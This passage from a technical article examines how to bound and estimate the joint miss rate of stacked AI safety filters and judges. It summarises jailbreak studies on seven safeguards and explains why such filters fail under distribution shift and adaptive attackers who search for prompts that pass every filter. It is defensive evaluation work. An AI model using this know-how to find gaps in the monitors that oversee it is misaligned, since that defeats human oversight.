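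With the shortcut, the evaluator in the example never learns how filter 3 performs on the 9,750 prompts that didn't reach it, and so can't tell what would happen if filter 1 were removed. A team that wants to compare different stacks should run every filter on every prompt.

### What joint measurements added in two studies

Li measured the benefit of a direct test on a two-stage intrusion detector. The event that Li bounds is a failure of *at least one* stage, not a joint failure. Allowing each stage a 5% error rate guarantees a total of no more than 10%, which Li calls the Bonferroni bound. Li then tried two ways of improving on it, using six language models and two datasets:

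| Method | Average upper limit | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni bound, no audit | 10.0% | |
| Modular certificate, from limits on each stage and their overlap | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Direct audit, counting cases in which either stage failed | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The observed failure rate was 7.3%. With only two stages, the single rates and the overlap determine the true failure rate exactly, so the modular certificate does worse than the direct audit only because it has to allow for error in three estimates instead of one.

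The direct audit needed a large sample to be worthwhile. With 397 test cases from one dataset and 109 from the other, its average limit was 12.4%, worse than the 10% guaranteed without an audit. The 8.6% limit came from audits of 3,500 and 1,376 cases, and even then the limit was below 10% for only seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Li shows that the modular certificate can't gain anything from the overlap until the audit contains at least one case in which both stages fail. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the audit needs a number of cases roughly equal to three divided by the overlap. That number ranged from 102 to 2,966 across the combinations. The sample needed to prove that the total failure rate is below 10% grows instead with the inverse square of the margin between the true rate and that target, so halving the margin makes the necessary audit about four times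 as large.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much data on groups of three adds to pairwise data. They gave 717 retail and financial tasks to four AI workers running the same model, and used fixed code to check whether each worker had met its requirements. They bound the probability that *all four* workers succeed, although the system needs only three to succeed. Mathematically, this is like a joint miss, with "succeeds" in place of "misses". All four succeeded on 382 tasks, or 53.3%.

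The table compares their results with a direct count, calculated here from the 382 successes at the same overall 95% confidence:

| Information used | Range if the measured rates were exact | Certified floor | Certified ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single and pairwise rates | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% | 60.9% |
| Single, pairwise and three-way rates | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% | 59.6% |
| Direct count of all four | 53.3% | about 50% | about 57% |

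Adding the four three-way rates raised the certified floor from 24.55% to 41.16% without any new tasks. But the pairwise floor was so low mainly because of sampling error. With exact pairwise rates, it would have been 50.8%. The linear program gives a lower floor because it allows all ten estimates to be wrong in the most damaging combination. The direct count avoids most of that loss.

For joint misses, the upper bound matters more than the lower bound, which is useful to someone who wants the workers to succeed. The three-way rates tightened the upper bound by only 1.3 percentage points in this study, so the large gain in the lower bound would be a poor guide to how much the same measurements would help with filters.

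Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether a larger sample can make up for a wrong model of dependence. They simulated three components that each succeeded 60% of the time. Each pair succeeded together 46.5% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to those rates predicted that all three would succeed together 39.2% of the time, but the true rate in the simulation was 33.0%. The model's 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 cases. With 2,000 cases it was correct in only 1% of trials, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's floor was correct in every trial.

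## Live traffic, changed prompts and attackers

Every bound so far assumes that all the rates describe the same distribution of prompts. A larger test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix the mismatch if the miss rates were measured on one distribution, the overlaps were measured on another and the deployed system receives prompts from a third.

### Correct measurements that don't fit together

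Suppose there are four kinds of harmful prompt. Filter A misses only the first kind, B only the second and C only the third, and all three catch the fourth. A buyer collects one report for each pair, and each report uses a different test set:

| Filters tested | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | each misses 40%, no shared misses |
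| A and C | 40% | 0% | 40% | 20% | each misses 40%, no shared misses |
| B and C | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% | each misses 40%, no shared misses |

The reports can't all describe the same population of prompts, even though each filter has the same miss rate in both of its tests. In a single population, three groups of misses that never overlap would make up 120% of the prompts. The Bonferroni ceiling shows the inconsistency because it comes out negative, at 100% − 120% + 0%, or −20%.

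The buyer is lucky to get an impossible answer, because it shows that something is wrong. If the miss rates were 30% instead of 40%, the reports would be consistent, and the zero overlaps would imply that no harmful prompt gets past all three filters. But if 5% of the harmful prompts in live traffic were of a fifth kind that no test set included and every filter missed, the joint miss rate would be at least 5%.

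Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they combine diagnostic tests. They often have only partial information about each test, sometimes from studies in different settings (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities. They use "behaviour" to mean a harmful task, which an attacker can request with many prompts.

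| Quantity | What the evaluator measures |
| --- | --- |
| Shared behaviours | how often the same behaviour gets past both filters when someone attacks each filter separately |
| Shared prompts | how often the same prompt gets past both filters |
| Assembled stack | how often an attack on the whole system succeeds |

The bounds use the overlap between the filters' misses, so they apply only when the filters are tested on the same prompts. The share of behaviours that both filters miss can be much higher than the share of prompts that both miss, because a different prompt may get a behaviour past each filter. Suppose each of 100 behaviours has two prompts, one that gets past only filter A and one that gets past only filter B. Each filter then misses all 100 behaviours, even though no single prompt gets past both.

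The share of behaviours on which both attacks succeed can also be much lower than the share of prompts that get past both filters. Suppose the attack on filter A succeeds on 50 behaviours, the attack on filter B succeeds on the other 50, and every successful prompt would also get past the other filter. The attacks then succeed on none of the same behaviours, although all 100 prompts get past both filters.

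Neither quantity bounds what gets past the assembled stack. The stack may be harder to beat than separate tests suggest, because an attacker needs one prompt that gets past every filter, or easier, because an attacker can search for such prompts, including ones that appear in no test set. If one filter alters the prompt, the later filters receive a version that nobody tested them on.

### Seven filters, separately and together

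Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two probes that read the protected model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- an aggregator that puts several altered copies of the prompt to the model and returns a response of the majority type

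The last two change how the model responds instead of blocking prompts, so an attack counts as successful in the study if the model gives a harmful response. The attacks were automated searches covering 100 behaviours, repeated three times.

With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator cut it to 65%, while each of the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%.

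For shared behaviours, the correlations among the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model were correlated about as strongly, at 0.62 on average. How easily each behaviour could be elicited from the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the average correlation among safeguards. The results therefore aren't good evidence that the safeguards have common weaknesses, and they don't show which ones would work poorly together.

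Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts to measure overlap in the prompts that several safeguards missed. The results for the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything, so both also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model. Including the unprotected model in such a test shows whether two filters share a weakness or do nothing.

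Finally, they attacked several assembled stacks. For comparison, they counted the behaviours that had got past every member of the stack in separate tests:

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack | Best single member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Improbable text and unusual tokens | 65% | 72% | 72% |
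| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual tokens and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six, without the guard model, on Llama 2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The first comparison is uninformative because so few attacks got past all seven safeguards. In every other row, the estimate is significantly lower than the measured rate. The estimate already allows for overlap, because it counts behaviours instead of multiplying rates. Multiplying the six rates in the second row would give about 14%.

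Chance in the attacks could explain much of the gap that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. A behaviour counts towards the estimate only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and an attack can fail through bad luck. With no safeguards present, two runs that each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. That gap of 7 percentage points is about the same as the gaps for the four pairs. The estimate is too optimistic for a deployer whatever the cause.

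The results for harmless prompts are clearer evidence of interactions, because the same 100 prompts went to every safeguard and to the full stack. In separate tests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Even with every overlap known, the inclusion–exclusion formula would have given 60%, because it assumes that each safeguard's verdict stays the same when the others are present. Here, some safeguards changed the input that others received.

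### Counting prompts that nobody saw

In a test, the evaluator knows how many prompts are harmful. In live traffic, reviewers usually look only at prompts that at least one filter flagged, so they don't see the harmful prompts that every filter missed. Without the total number of harmful prompts, they can't calculate even a single filter's miss rate.

Ecologists solve a similar problem with capture–recapture when they estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the method to two lists of deaths. The estimated total is the lengths of the two lists multiplied together, divided by the number of deaths that appear on both.

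Suppose filter A flags 900 harmful prompts and filter B flags 800, with 760 in common. B caught 760 of A's 900, or 84.4%. If B does equally well on the prompts that A missed, its 800 catches are 84.4% of all the harmful prompts:

estimated total = 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

The two filters flagged 940 different prompts, so about 7 escaped both.

(The overlap is available only if both filters run on every prompt.)

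The estimate assumes, as the argument for stacking does, that the filters' errors are independent. If the errors are positively correlated, B catches a larger share of the prompts that A caught than of those A missed. The 84.4% then overstates B's overall catch rate, and the estimated total is too low.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, express the dependence as an odds ratio, which is 1 under independence. Only A caught 140 of the prompts and only B caught 40, so

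escaped both = odds ratio × 140 × 40 / 760

| Odds ratio | Escaped both | Total | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 947 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 37 | 977 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 74 | 1,014 | 7.3% |
| 50 | 368 | 1,308 | 28% |

Every row produces the same records: 760 prompts that both filters caught, 140 that only A caught and 40 that only B caught. The independence model has three unknowns, the total and the two catch rates, so it can fit any three counts perfectly, and these records can't be used to test it. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) therefore calls the independence assumption "impossible to verify" from such data.

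Sun and colleagues recommend giving a range based on how strong the dependence could plausibly be. An evaluator who can justify an odds ratio between 1 and 10 could report that between 7 and 74 prompts escaped, before allowing for sampling error. The evaluator would need evidence other than these counts to justify that range of odds ratios.

### Trying the estimate where the answer is known

Yang's labelled test can show how well the method works, because the number of actions that escaped is known. The calculations below are new and count a referral to a human as a catch.

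Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both caught 471 of the 560 harmful actions, and each caught 30 that the other missed. The capture–recapture estimate of the number both missed is 30 × 30 / 471, or about 2. The actual number was 29, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 15. For the pattern-matching rules and Opus, whose misses were almost uncorrelated, the estimate is 8 and the actual number was 7. Someone who saw only the caught actions couldn't tell which of the two estimates was accurate.

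A third filter makes it possible to check whether two filters are correlated among the prompts that the third one catches. The evaluator still has to assume something about the prompts that it misses. The usual assumption is that the odds ratio between two filters is the same for both groups, which gives

escaped all three = (only A × only B × only C × all three) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

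Each term is the number of prompts caught by exactly the filters it names. For the three Claude judges, the formula estimates that 196 actions escaped. The actual number was 26, so an estimate that was far too low with two judges becomes far too high with three. (Some of the counts are small, which makes this estimate imprecise.)

The formula fails in the opposite direction on the blind-spot stack, in which all the filters miss the same 10,000 of a million prompts and no two share any other miss. If an evaluator uses three of those filters, no prompt is caught by only one, so the formula estimates that nothing escaped. It would have given the correct answer of 10,000 with any two of them.

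Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that, however many lists there are, models that fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, because each depends on an assumption about the cases missing from every list. They advise against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify such an assumption for the data at hand.

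*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents whose logs had lost some records. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. (Another 23 runs had failed integrity checks.) This coverage depended on a record of the final state of the agent's environment, which didn't come from the logging software. With the two software logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

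Theodoro also simulated losses that were 20% higher for actions that couldn't be detected from the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider than before, so an evaluator would have had no reason to distrust it.

### Checking what no filter flagged

Disease screening programmes have the same gap in their data. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analyses a study in which 5,727 people took two stool tests for colorectal cancer and large polyps. The 367 who tested positive on at least one were due for a full examination, which found disease in 29, but the other 5,360 had no such examination.

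Using expert opinion about how good each test is, Liu and colleagues estimate that the two tests together catch about 81% of cases. The estimate from the same data falls to 40% under more pessimistic assumptions and rises to 95% under more optimistic ones.

The obvious remedy is to examine a random sample of the people, or prompts, that passed every test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends considering this when designing a study, but warns that the sample must be large enough to contain a useful number of missed cases.

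That can take a lot of work for a filter stack. Suppose the 940 flagged prompts came from a total of a million. If 74 harmful ones escaped, reviewers would need to read about 40,000 unflagged prompts to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 7 escaped, they would need to read several hundred thousand. Still, without any assumption about correlation, a random sample gives a valid upper limit on how many escaped, provided the reviewers recognise harmful prompts.

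### When the mix of prompts changes

A stack's joint miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the filters. In the earlier example with five filters, each filter misses 80% of hard prompts and 5% of easy ones. The table shows what happens as hard prompts become more common:

| Share of hard prompts | Miss rate of each filter | Miss overlap of each pair | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
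| 5% | 8.75% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 32.1% | 16.4% |

An evaluator who tested the stack on the first mix would have reported a ceiling of 3.4%, the smallest overlap. That ceiling was correct for that mix, but the joint miss rate on the last mix is almost five times as high.

A deployer who knows how much the mix of prompts might change can adjust for it. If no kind of prompt is more than *w* times as common in live traffic as in the test, the joint miss rate is at most *w* times as high, because each kind contributes its share of prompts multiplied by the rate at which it gets past every filter. In this example, hard prompts become ten times as common and the joint miss rate rises tenfold. No value of *w* covers a kind of prompt that was absent from the test.

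A change may be visible in the records of live traffic. In the example, when 5% of prompts are hard, each filter catches 94% of the prompts that another filter catches. When 50% are hard, it catches 82% of them. A team could watch for a drop like this and run a new test, although it couldn't work out the new joint miss rate from the drop alone.

Such changes can be large. Yang's pattern-matching rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of the first two collections but 52.9% in the third. The pooled miss rate of 13.4% depends on how many actions came from each collection. If half of a deployer's harmful actions resembled the second collection and half the third, the rules would miss about 29% of them.

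Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Counting referrals as misses, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. So at least 431 + 336 − 558 = 209 pieces, or 37%, must have slipped past both the rules and the best judge.

The correlations changed too. On Yang's main test, the failures of the rules and a judge were close to independent. On the new collection, their joint failure rate was about midway between the rates expected under independence and complete overlap, so the near-zero correlation on the main test was not a fixed property of the two kinds of filter.

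### Someone who chooses the prompts

Joint miss rates weight each prompt by how often it occurs, but attackers can choose which prompts to send. Even if only 10 in a million harmful prompts get past every filter, an attacker needs to find just one of them and can then send it repeatedly until somebody fixes the gap. The factor *w* by which a kind of prompt can become more common then has no limit.

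An attacker who chose prompts at random from the test population would eventually get one past all the filters. With a joint miss rate of 1.64%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 42 tries. At 0.001%, it takes about 69,000 tries, which is a lot for a person but may not be for a program. Attackers who learn from each failure could need far fewer.

A low correlation between filters doesn't prevent this. Yang says the near-zero correlations between the rules and the judges describe particular collections of actions, not the worst case. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on getting it past the judges.

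Alotaibi and Ahmed found that changing the attack method can change which filter looks best. Against their first method, the guard model let through 3% of attempts, far fewer than any other safeguard. Against a second method, which they tested with only about a thirtieth as many prompts, it let through 19%. This was little better than having no protection, since the second method succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model. The system prompt that encourages refusals let through 75% under the first method but only 7% under the second.

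For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that a figure for how well filters complement each other means little without a description of the attacker and the protected model. They also recommend attacking the complete stack. When they attacked Llama 2 behind all seven safeguards, none of their 300 attempts succeeded. They report this as no successful attack within their search budget, not as a success rate of zero. If the attempts had been 300 random prompts, the upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 1%, but that limit would not apply to an attacker with a different method or more time.
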